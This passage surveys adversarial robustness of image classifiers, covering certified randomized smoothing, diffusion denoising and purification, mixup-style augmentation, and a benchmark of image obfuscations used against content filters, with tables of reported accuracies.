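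A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If g confidently classifies a dog as a wolf, the label "wolf" may have a large certified radius. Certified accuracy at radius r therefore counts only images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### ResNet-50's certified accuracy

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on very noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on noisy images for each noise level σ. They certified 500 ImageNet images, so most of these figures have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

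| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The sudden drops to zero come from the limit of 3.8σ on the radius, which is 0.95 for the first row and 1.9 for the second. The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% at radius 2, but that radius is above the limit for σ = 0.5. The appendix correctly lists σ = 1. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the picture, so no single σ is best at every radius.

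These results were a clear advance in 2019 over Lécuyer and colleagues' classifier, which had a certified accuracy of 16% at radius 0.5. But certification reduces clean accuracy. At radius 2, smoothing certifies 19% of images with a network that labels 44% of unattacked images correctly. Li and colleagues' best adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 67.8% accurate on clean images and 24.3% accurate under attack at the same L2 budget. The 24.3% is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, which could be below 19%.

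### Adding a diffusion denoiser

Denoised smoothing removes the noise before classification, so the classifier does not need to be retrained. The theorem applies to any f, so f can consist of a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. Hadi Salman and colleagues trained such denoisers in 2020. They certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below Cohen and colleagues' result.

Diffusion models provided much better denoisers. These networks are trained to recover images from noisy versions, and they generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) placed a diffusion model in front of a classifier, both off the shelf.

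A diffusion model expects a weighted mixture of image and noise:

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

Diffusion models scale down an image's pixel values when adding noise, but randomized smoothing does not, so Carlini and colleagues multiply the noisy image by √a, choosing a so that (1 − a)/a = σ². Their diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the width of the usual 0-to-1 range, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 and a is 0.5. They then run the denoiser once instead of hundreds of times, which is faster and more accurate, probably because each further step adds a little fresh noise and makes the denoiser generate more of the image.

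| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50 (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best other method without a denoiser, to 2022 | 57% | 45% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Salman and colleagues, denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |

The diffusion denoiser greatly improves certified accuracy at small radii but not at large ones. In Carlini and colleagues' table, their method is slightly behind methods without a denoiser at radii of 1.5 and 2.0, although they claim to beat those methods at every radius up to 2. The gain at small radii can't be credited to the denoiser alone, because their classifier is BEiT-large, a transformer with 305 million parameters that used extra training data and has a clean accuracy of 88.6%. Certified accuracy would probably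 be lower with ResNet-50.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Part of the weakness at large radii comes from errors in the denoising. If the true noise is σe and the model estimates it as σê, the denoised image is

x + σ(e − ê)

so the same error in ê does more damage at higher noise levels. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adapt the classifier to these errors. They use a gradient step to find noise that makes the denoised image hard to classify, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. With a BEiT-v2 classifier of 87 million parameters, certified accuracy was 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 56% at 1.5, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0.

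These are the highest ImageNet figures among the methods described here, but they come from only 100 images. Fine-tuning on ordinary random noise gave 68% at radius 0.5, a difference of about six images. The advantage appears at all six radii tested, which is more convincing than the gap at any single radius, though it is only one percentage point at radius 2.0.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image. The original theorem doesn't allow this, because a perturbation might change the chosen σ as well as the label. They therefore choose σ with a second smoothed classifier and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. On ImageNet they report improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are probably relative gains, as their CIFAR-10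 figures are. The second classifier adds about 60% to the computation.

Other recent work has focused on speed. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that DensePure, a smoothing method that runs several denoising steps and combines several votes, takes 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. Lei and colleagues instead train a network to give similar internal responses to an image at neighbouring noise levels, which lets it classify noisy images in one pass without a separate denoiser. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues', with about 1/85 of the computation.

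*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but they require a more complex procedure than the original theorem, which needs only a count of votes.

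### How small the certified changes are

All these radii are well below 6.1, the L2 norm of a change of 4/255 in every pixel value. Blending in an overlay at 25% opacity makes a much larger change. If the overlay differs from the photograph by a root-mean-square value of 0.4, the L2 norm of that change is 0.25 × 0.4 × √150,528, or about 39.

| Change to the image | L2 length |
|---|---|
| Certified radius with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 | 1.16 |
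| Largest radius in the tables above | 3 |
| 4/255 in every pixel value | 6.1 |
| Blend at 25% opacity | 39 |

A radius of 3 covers a uniform change of just under two brightness levels, or the same blend at about 2% opacity. Covering all perturbations within 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than one and a half times the full brightness range. At σ = 1, the procedure would need about 12 billion copies, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

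Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified ℓ2 radius, because averaging neighbouring pixels halves the noise. But the larger size also doubles the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation that changes every value by four levels, so higher resolution doesn't bring that perturbation within the certified radius.

Certifying robustness to the blend would require a σ of at least 10, and that much noise would hide almost all of the picture. A certificate of that size would also be undesirable, because Gaziv and colleagues changed what people saw in photographs with perturbations of length 30. A classifier that ignored every change of length 39 would therefore sometimes be wrong.

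A smoothed classifier may still label a particular blend correctly, because a change outside the certified radius does not necessarily alter the label. A useful guarantee for overlays would have to cover a narrower set of changes, such as one known pattern at any opacity up to 25%, rather than every change of the same length.

### Purification without a proof

Diffusion purification cleans the picture before an ordinary classifier receives it. Weili Nie and colleagues' 2022 version works as follows:

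1. Add noise to the possibly attacked image, up to a chosen level.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps to produce a clean image.
3. Classify that image.

Denoised smoothing and purification both denoise an image before classifying it. Denoised smoothing does this for thousands of noisy copies of the image and uses the vote among the predicted labels to certify robustness. Purification usually classifies only one cleaned image, which gives no certificate, so its robustness has to be measured with attacks.

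Nie and colleagues reported early tests that suggested strong robustness. They also proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) attributes purification's success to this convergence. The proof doesn't establish that the noise level used brings the distributions close enough for purification to work. At σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 6.1 is still 12 times the noise's standard deviation in its own direction. More noise would hide it better but also destroy more of the photograph. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), which proposes a competing method, also argues that the perturbation can survive the noise and remain in the purified image.

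Later evaluations lowered the estimates of how much robustness purification provides. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one evaluation that found the gains overestimated and another that put robust accuracy at 45.83%, presumably on CIFAR-10. Purification is hard to attack properly because it is random and the gradient has to pass through many steps. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another purification method, notes that denoising can take several hundred steps and describes running fewer, longer steps as the most precise way to approximate the gradient.

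A 100-step PGD attack that averages over 20 random draws would need 400,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model per image if the defense uses 200 denoising steps. Evaluators therefore use small samples of images, such as the 512 in the adaptive tests in *NADD*.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reported a much lower figure from a smaller test. It attacked a purification defence with PGD at 8/255, computing gradients through the whole defence and averaging over its randomness. After 100 iterations, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images that the defence had labelled correctly at the start. With so few images, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 7% to 25%. Some of the failures may also be due to the defence's own randomness, if "worst-case" means that one wrong label in any iteration counts as a failure. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs, or about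 an hour and a half of GPU time per image.

The defence also takes a lot of compute, because it runs several hundred passes through a large diffusion model for each label from ResNet-50. A single-step denoiser needs less compute and, with enough votes, also certifies the label, but only against small perturbations.

### Would denoising remove an overlay?

Denoising probably won't remove a large, regular overlay. Suppose a coloured shape covers 1,000 pixels and changes each by 0.2 in one colour channel. Noise with σ = 0.5 hides the change at any single pixel, but averaging over the shape reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.016, and the change is more than 12 times that. A denoiser trained to recover whatever is under the noise should recover the shape along with the photograph.

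A diffusion model might still remove the overlay, because grids of translucent polygons are rare in its training photographs. But this would require adding enough noise to hide the polygons, which are often as large as the object's parts. With that much noise, the model might also replace a dog's muzzle with a plausible one from another breed.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* claims that existing defences fail against unrestricted attacks, whose changes are not limited by any norm. Visible overlays would fit that description, but the claim is general, not a measurement on overlays. A direct test would pass Zimmerli and colleagues' circle-masked images through a denoiser at several noise levels and then classify them with an ordinary ResNet-50. Doing the same with the unmasked photographs would separate the errors caused by the mask from those caused by the denoising.

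## Training on blended and obfuscated images

Smoothing and purification probably do not remove a visible overlay. A more direct defence is to train the network on images that contain blends or other alterations. For ResNet-50, this works very well against the alterations used in training and much less well against new ones. It gives almost no protection against strong gradient-based attacks. Adversarial training also gives little protection against visible alterations.

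### Mixup, CutMix and AugMix

Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it as

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where each label y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for all the others. The second image is an overlay with opacity 1 − λ. The software draws a new λ at random from a beta distribution, whose shape parameters were both 0.2 for ResNet-50. With that setting, about two thirds of the mixtures contain less than 10% of one of the two images, so most of them look nearly normal.

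Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image shows a dog and the second a cat. Where the dog picture has a pixel value of 200 and the cat picture 100, the mixture has 170. The label is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, and the loss is

−0.7 ln p(dog) − 0.3 ln p(cat)

Mixup labels an image blended from 70% dog and 30% cat as 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. The cross-entropy loss on this image is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives dog a probability of 0.7 and cat 0.3. If the network gives 0.99 to dog and 0.01 to cat, the loss is 1.39. Mixup therefore discourages the network from giving almost no probability to the class of the fainter picture.

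CutMix mixes labels in the same way but pastes a rectangle of one image into the other. With a mask m that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, the image is

x̃ = m · x₁ + (1 − m) · x₂

and λ is the share of the area outside the rectangle. At λ = 0.7 the pasted piece could be a square about 123 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 picture. The label is still 70% dog, even if the square covers the dog's head.

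AugMix needs only one photograph. It makes several altered copies, usually three, using random sequences of operations such as rotation and a reduction in the number of colours. It averages the copies with random weights w that add up to 1, then blends the average with the original:

x̃ = vx + (1 − v)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

The label does not change, and an extra loss term penalizes differences between the network's predicted probabilities for the original image and its mixtures.

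AugMix is meant to make networks more robust to corruptions such as noise and blur, whereas mixup and CutMix are used mainly to improve clean accuracy. Over 200 epochs, mixup lowered ResNet-50's top-1 error from 23.6% to 22.1%. On CIFAR-10, mixing both images and labels lowered a smaller ResNet's error from 5.53% to 4.24%, while mixing only the images and keeping the label of the more heavily weighted image lowered it only to 5.17%. Very long training can reverse the benefit, according to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), perhaps because the network eventually fits the noise that mixed labels introduce.

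### Mixup against gradient-based attacks

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also attacked ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. For the transfer tests, they used a separate, ordinarily trained ResNet-101 as the surrogate. The table converts their error rates to accuracy.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Iterative FGSM (ten steps), white-box | 0.1% | 0.4% |
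| FGSM, transfer | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Iterative FGSM, transfer | 42.7% | 59.1% |

Mixup noticeably improves robustness to a single-step white-box attack, but a ten-step attack within the same budget removes almost all of the gain. Under the ten-step attack, the mixup network's top-5 accuracy fell to 4.2%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 6.6%. Mixup looks better against transfer attacks, but that comparison favours it because the surrogate had the same architecture and training method as the ordinary network.

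Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, offer an explanation for the gain against FGSM. They show that the mixup loss, expanded to second order around each training image, equals the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on the first and second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. For a two-class linear classifier that labels all its training images correctly, they prove that this approximate mixup loss is never smaller than a similar approximation of the loss under a small L2 attack, so training that lowers the mixup loss also limits the loss under attack. They extend the result to networks with ReLUs and max-pooling.

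The attacks this covers are very small. In the linear case, with both shape parameters equal to a, the theorem's formula gives an attack size of at most

a / (2a + 1) × the distance from the image to the decision boundary

For a = 0.2, that is one seventh of the distance. The dog image in the three-input example is 0.094 from the boundary, so the theorem covers perturbations up to about 0.013. No perturbation that small can change a linear classifier's label, with or without mixup. The theorem limits how much an attack can raise the loss, but it doesn't show that mixup moves the boundary further away.

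*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with one input, x, which can be −1 or 1. The label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. Ordinary logistic regression gives the score a slope of ln 3, or about 1.10. The paper proves that this slope is not optimal for mixup, and the sign of the gradient there means that mixup training would make the slope smaller. The predicted probabilities would then change more slowly with x. But if the two inputs are equally common, symmetry keeps the decision boundary at zero, so an attacker needs the same change in x as before to reverse the predicted label.

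Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that mixup helps against small attacks, which they say tend to take a single step. They leave open whether mixup combined with adversarial training could resist iterative attacks. However, an attack's budget is separate from its number of steps. The two attacks in the ResNet-101 tests had the same budget and differed only in the number of steps.

Newer results are consistent with mixup giving a modest benefit at very small perturbation budgets. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, modern training recipes raised ResNet-50's accuracy at 0.5/255. Recipes of this kind include mixup, but they also changed several other things, so mixup may account for only part of the gain.

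### A benchmark of attempts to evade content filters

People who post banned pictures online can alter them visibly to evade filters, as long as viewers can still tell what the pictures show. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google built a test around this threat in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023). They modelled its 22 manipulations on attempts to get past the company's image filters. None requires access to the network under test. Networks may train on 19 of the manipulations, and the other three are only for testing.

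| Kind | Available for training | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | Coloured noise blocks, halftone printing, inverted stripes | Triangular areas with reduced contrast |
| Transformations | Shifted lines, rotated blocks, rotation, perspective, swirls, waves | – |
| Compositions | Shrunken picture on a photograph, on its own blurred copy or inside a noisy border | Picture placed in a scene, for example on a phone screen |
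| Overlays | Icons, text, another photograph, strips of another photograph | Coloured pattern over a greyscale copy |
| Made with neural networks | Adversarial patches, painting styles, textures | – |

To choose the strength of each manipulation, Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings that most reduced a large ResNet's performance. They then looked at 50 examples and weakened the manipulation if more than two were unrecognisable. This is a better safeguard than most studies of overlays have, but it relies on the researchers' judgement, and they report no experiment with outside participants.

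The task is also easier than ordinary ImageNet classification. It uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and clock, which cover 207 of the 1,000 original classes. The software averages the network's probabilities over the original classes in each broad class, then picks the broad class with the highest average. Every broad class counts equally in the accuracy, because dogs alone would otherwise account for more than half of it.

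The main score is a worst case over the three held-out manipulations, so an image counts as correct only if the network labels all three altered versions correctly. A program that always answered "dog" would score 6.25%, because it would label every version of every dog image correctly. Several of the ResNet-50 scores below are lower than that.

Averaging over member classes can distort the results for uncertain networks. There are 109 dog classes but only one aeroplane class. If a network gives 90% to "Labrador retriever" and 1% to "airliner", the dog average is only 0.83%, so the picture is classified as an aeroplane. This rarely affects confident networks, and ResNet-50 still labels about 97% of unaltered pictures correctly. The averaging may partly explain why CLIP ViT-L14, a large transformer trained on captioned images, has an accuracy on unaltered pictures of 88.0% when classes count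 equally but only 56.6% when images count equally.

### What mixup adds to ResNet-50

Stimberg and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on unobfuscated images with seven kinds of augmentation. All seven raised the worst-case score, but only CutMix and mixup improved accuracy on each of the three held-out obfuscations.

| Training | Coloured pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Picture in a scene | Worst case |
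|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 9.4% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 2.0% |
| AugMix | 12.7% | 21.1% | 52.1% | 4.6% |
| CutMix | 11.0% | 14.2% | 60.9% | 5.1% |
| Mixup | 29.6% | 22.5% | 61.4% | 8.7% |

Mixup's advantage is much clearer on the overlays in the training group, which these networks had also never seen. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 88.3% with another photograph overlaid, from 14.7% to 44.3% with icons, and from 11.8% to 61.5% with text. CutMix did best where the picture is cut up or shown in only part of the frame. For example, it raised accuracy on inverted stripes from 33.1% to 78.0%. Each method helps most with changes similar to those it makes to training images. Mixup also had one large drawback, which was that accuracy under adversarial patches fell from 68.3% to 22.7%.

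The scoring may make mixup look somewhat better than it is. Stimberg and colleagues chose overlay photographs that show nothing from the 16 broad classes, and the score ignores the 793 ImageNet classes outside them. If a mixup network is given an image of a dog overlaid with a fence and assigns most of its probability to the fence, it can still be marked correct. A test with all thousand classes would count that as an error.

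### Training on known manipulations

The next experiment trained ResNet-50 on all 19 available manipulations, with unmodified images making up half of the training set. Accuracy on those 19 manipulations ranged from 80.6% to 93.7%, and accuracy on unmodified images did not fall. The model still had difficulty with the held-out manipulations.

| ResNet-50 | Coloured pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Picture in a scene | Worst case |
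|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 10.7% | 11.0% | 29.8% | 1.5% |
| With all 19 manipulations | 36.1% | 22.1% | 34.7% | 5.4% |
| Public weights, ordinary training | 34.9% | 15.2% | 34.8% | 4.9% |

The gain from training on the manipulations looks small compared with the last row. That network uses publicly available weights and was presumably not trained on any of the manipulations, but it does almost as well as the networks that were. Stimberg and colleagues cropped every training picture to 224 × 224 pixels before training, which they expected to reduce accuracy, so part of the improvement in their own networks may only make up for a weaker starting point.

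The augmentation results come from a second training set-up, with a different optimiser and batch size. In that set-up, training on the 19 manipulations gave a worst-case score of 7.4%, compared with 8.7% for mixup alone. Blending random photographs therefore helped worst-case performance at least as much as training on 19 of the evasion methods the benchmark was designed to represent.

Using a larger ResNet or a different training algorithm didn't help much. ResNet-200 scored 6.6%, compared with 5.4% for ResNet-50. Four training algorithms designed to handle changes in the data scored between 4.7% and 5.4%.

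### Why the lessons don't carry over

Stimberg and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on 18 of the 19 manipulations and tested it on the one left out. If this training taught the network to recognize altered images in general, accuracy should be high whichever manipulation was left out.

| Missing manipulation | Accuracy with all 19 | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted stripes | 91.6% | 85.6% |
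| Another photograph | 87.5% | 66.5% |
| Text | 89.3% | 47.0% |
| Icons | 87.8% | 19.5% |

The icon result is the most striking. Accuracy under icons was 13.9% without any manipulations in training, and training on the other 18 manipulations, including text and photograph overlays, raised it by less than six points. In the other set-up, Mixup raised accuracy by about 30 points from a similar starting level.

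One likely reason is that the training overlays vary little. The photograph overlay uses only ten photographs, the icon overlay ten icons and the text overlay 13 strings, so a network can do well by learning to discount those particular shapes. Mixup uses any of the 1.28 million training photographs as an overlay, at any opacity, so memorising individual overlays is much less useful. One could test this by training with photograph overlays drawn from sets of ten, a thousand or a million photographs, then measuring accuracy under icon and text overlays.

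Training on one manipulation improves accuracy on others that damage the picture in similar ways. Training only on pictures with strips of another photograph raised accuracy on inverted stripes from 26.8% to 73.8%, and on shifted lines from 34.1% to 67.4%. In both cases the network has to recognise an object from alternating strips. The gain can be larger in one direction than in the other. Training on shrunken pictures placed on photographs raised accuracy by more than 30 points when the background was a blurred copy of the picture, but training on blurred backgrounds raised accuracy on photographic backgrounds by only about ten points.

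Two of the held-out manipulations also remove information that every training manipulation may leave intact. One puts a coloured pattern over a greyscale copy of the image, which removes the original colours, and the other uses triangles that reduce contrast by different amounts in different areas. Fine-tuning on geometric masks was similarly limited, helping ResNet-50 more reliably with new shapes than with new colours.

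### Larger networks and wider pretraining

Some networks that had never been trained on these manipulations did far better than the ResNet-50 trained on them. Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 pretrained networks, and the table lists a few of them, including Big Transfer (BiT), a family of modified ResNets. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images.

| Network | Training images | Coloured pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Picture in a scene | Worst case |
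|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 45.9% | 26.2% | 38.0% | 8.3% |
| BiT ResNet-152, four times as wide | ImageNet | 43.4% | 24.9% | 44.6% | 8.9% |
| The same | ImageNet-21K | 64.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 57.6% | 51.3% | 58.4% | 23.5% |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | ImageNet-21K | 82.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 53.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | Captioned images | 76.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 55.5% |
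| ViT-B8 | ImageNet-21K | 86.6% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 61.9% |

Among the BiT networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, the much larger ResNet-152 scored less than one percentage point higher than the ResNet-50. It reached 22.7% only with the larger dataset. Extra data did not help ConvNeXt-Base, which scored 42.2% when trained only on ImageNet and 40.2% with ImageNet-21K pretraining.

ConvNeXt-Tiny is the most useful comparison for ResNet-50 because it has only slightly more parameters (about 29 million) and was trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. It scored 23.5%, against 4.9% for the public ResNet-50. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt and vision transformers may benefit from a stem that cuts the image into patches, and they also point to ImageNet-21K pretraining. ConvNeXt-Tiny didn't have that pretraining, so it can't explain this result. The model's standard training recipe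 includes mixup and CutMix, so the recipe may matter as much as the architecture.

Stimberg and colleagues achieved the largest improvement in their study by training a vision transformer, ViT-B16, with mixup, CutMix and a third augmentation method, and then adding the 19 manipulations.

| ViT-B16 | Coloured pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Picture in a scene | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
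| Augmentation only | 57.5% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 30.7% |
| With all 19 manipulations | 84.6% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 57.7% |

Training on the same 19 manipulations added 27 points for the transformer, compared with about four for ResNet-50, so training on known manipulations doesn't always generalise poorly. But the transformer differed from ResNet-50 in its augmentation as well as its architecture. Training a ResNet-50 with mixup, CutMix and the 19 manipulations together would show how much of the gain an older network could achieve. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K added less than two points to either version of ViT-B16.

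The worst-case score rises to 80.4% if an image counts as correct whenever either ViT-B8 or CLIP ViT-L14 labels it correctly. Stimberg and colleagues take this as evidence that a single network could realistically improve to that level. A test with people would be stronger evidence, because accepting either network's answer also gives two chances to guess right.

In the 2025 geometric-mask experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues, newer and larger networks also did better, but the effects of size, data and training method were just as hard to separate.

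### Robustness to one kind of change does not bring the other

Stimberg and colleagues also combined obfuscation training with adversarial training at 4/255. The adversarial training used two steps of PGD, and the combined version perturbed both the ordinary and the obfuscated images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Coloured pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Picture in a scene | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
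| Ordinary | 12.3% | 12.6% | 51.6% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial | 10.9% | 10.9% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| 19 manipulations | 43.0% | 16.7% | 56.4% | 7.4% |
| Both | 31.2% | 14.4% | 36.5% | 4.6% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on every held-out manipulation, whether or not the network also trained on the other 19. The drop was largest for the picture-in-a-scene manipulation. The four networks' accuracies on clean images were within two points of one another, so a general loss of accuracy does not fully explain these drops.

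The results on the 19 other manipulations are more mixed. Without obfuscation training, adversarial training raised accuracy on waves with altered colours from 44.1% to 73.7%, on rotated blocks from 24.9% to 45.9%, and on text from 18.8% to 30.1%. But it lowered accuracy on pictures inside a noisy border from 41.4% to 8.5%, and on pictures in perspective from 59.0% to 26.4%.

A possible explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail and more on large, high-contrast features. Such a network should lose less accuracy when text or shuffled blocks disrupt the detail, and more when a manipulation shrinks the picture or reduces its contrast. The noisy border does both. Inverted stripes fit this explanation less well, because they disrupt detail, yet adversarial training lowered accuracy on them from 37.4% to 23.0%. A cleaner test would be to shrink pictures and reduce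 their contrast separately, with no other change.

Stimberg and colleagues report that training on obfuscations gave no robustness to norm-bounded attacks. This is expected because the manipulations are fixed in advance and do not follow the network's gradients, so the training never includes the small changes that most increase the network's loss.

Combined training could still be worthwhile for a system that faces both threats. The network trained on both kinds of image had a worst-case score of 4.6%, three times that of the network with adversarial training alone, and it labelled between 72.6% and 94.3% of pictures correctly under the 19 known manipulations. Running AutoAttack at 4/255 on both networks would show whether combined training reduced robustness to small perturbations.
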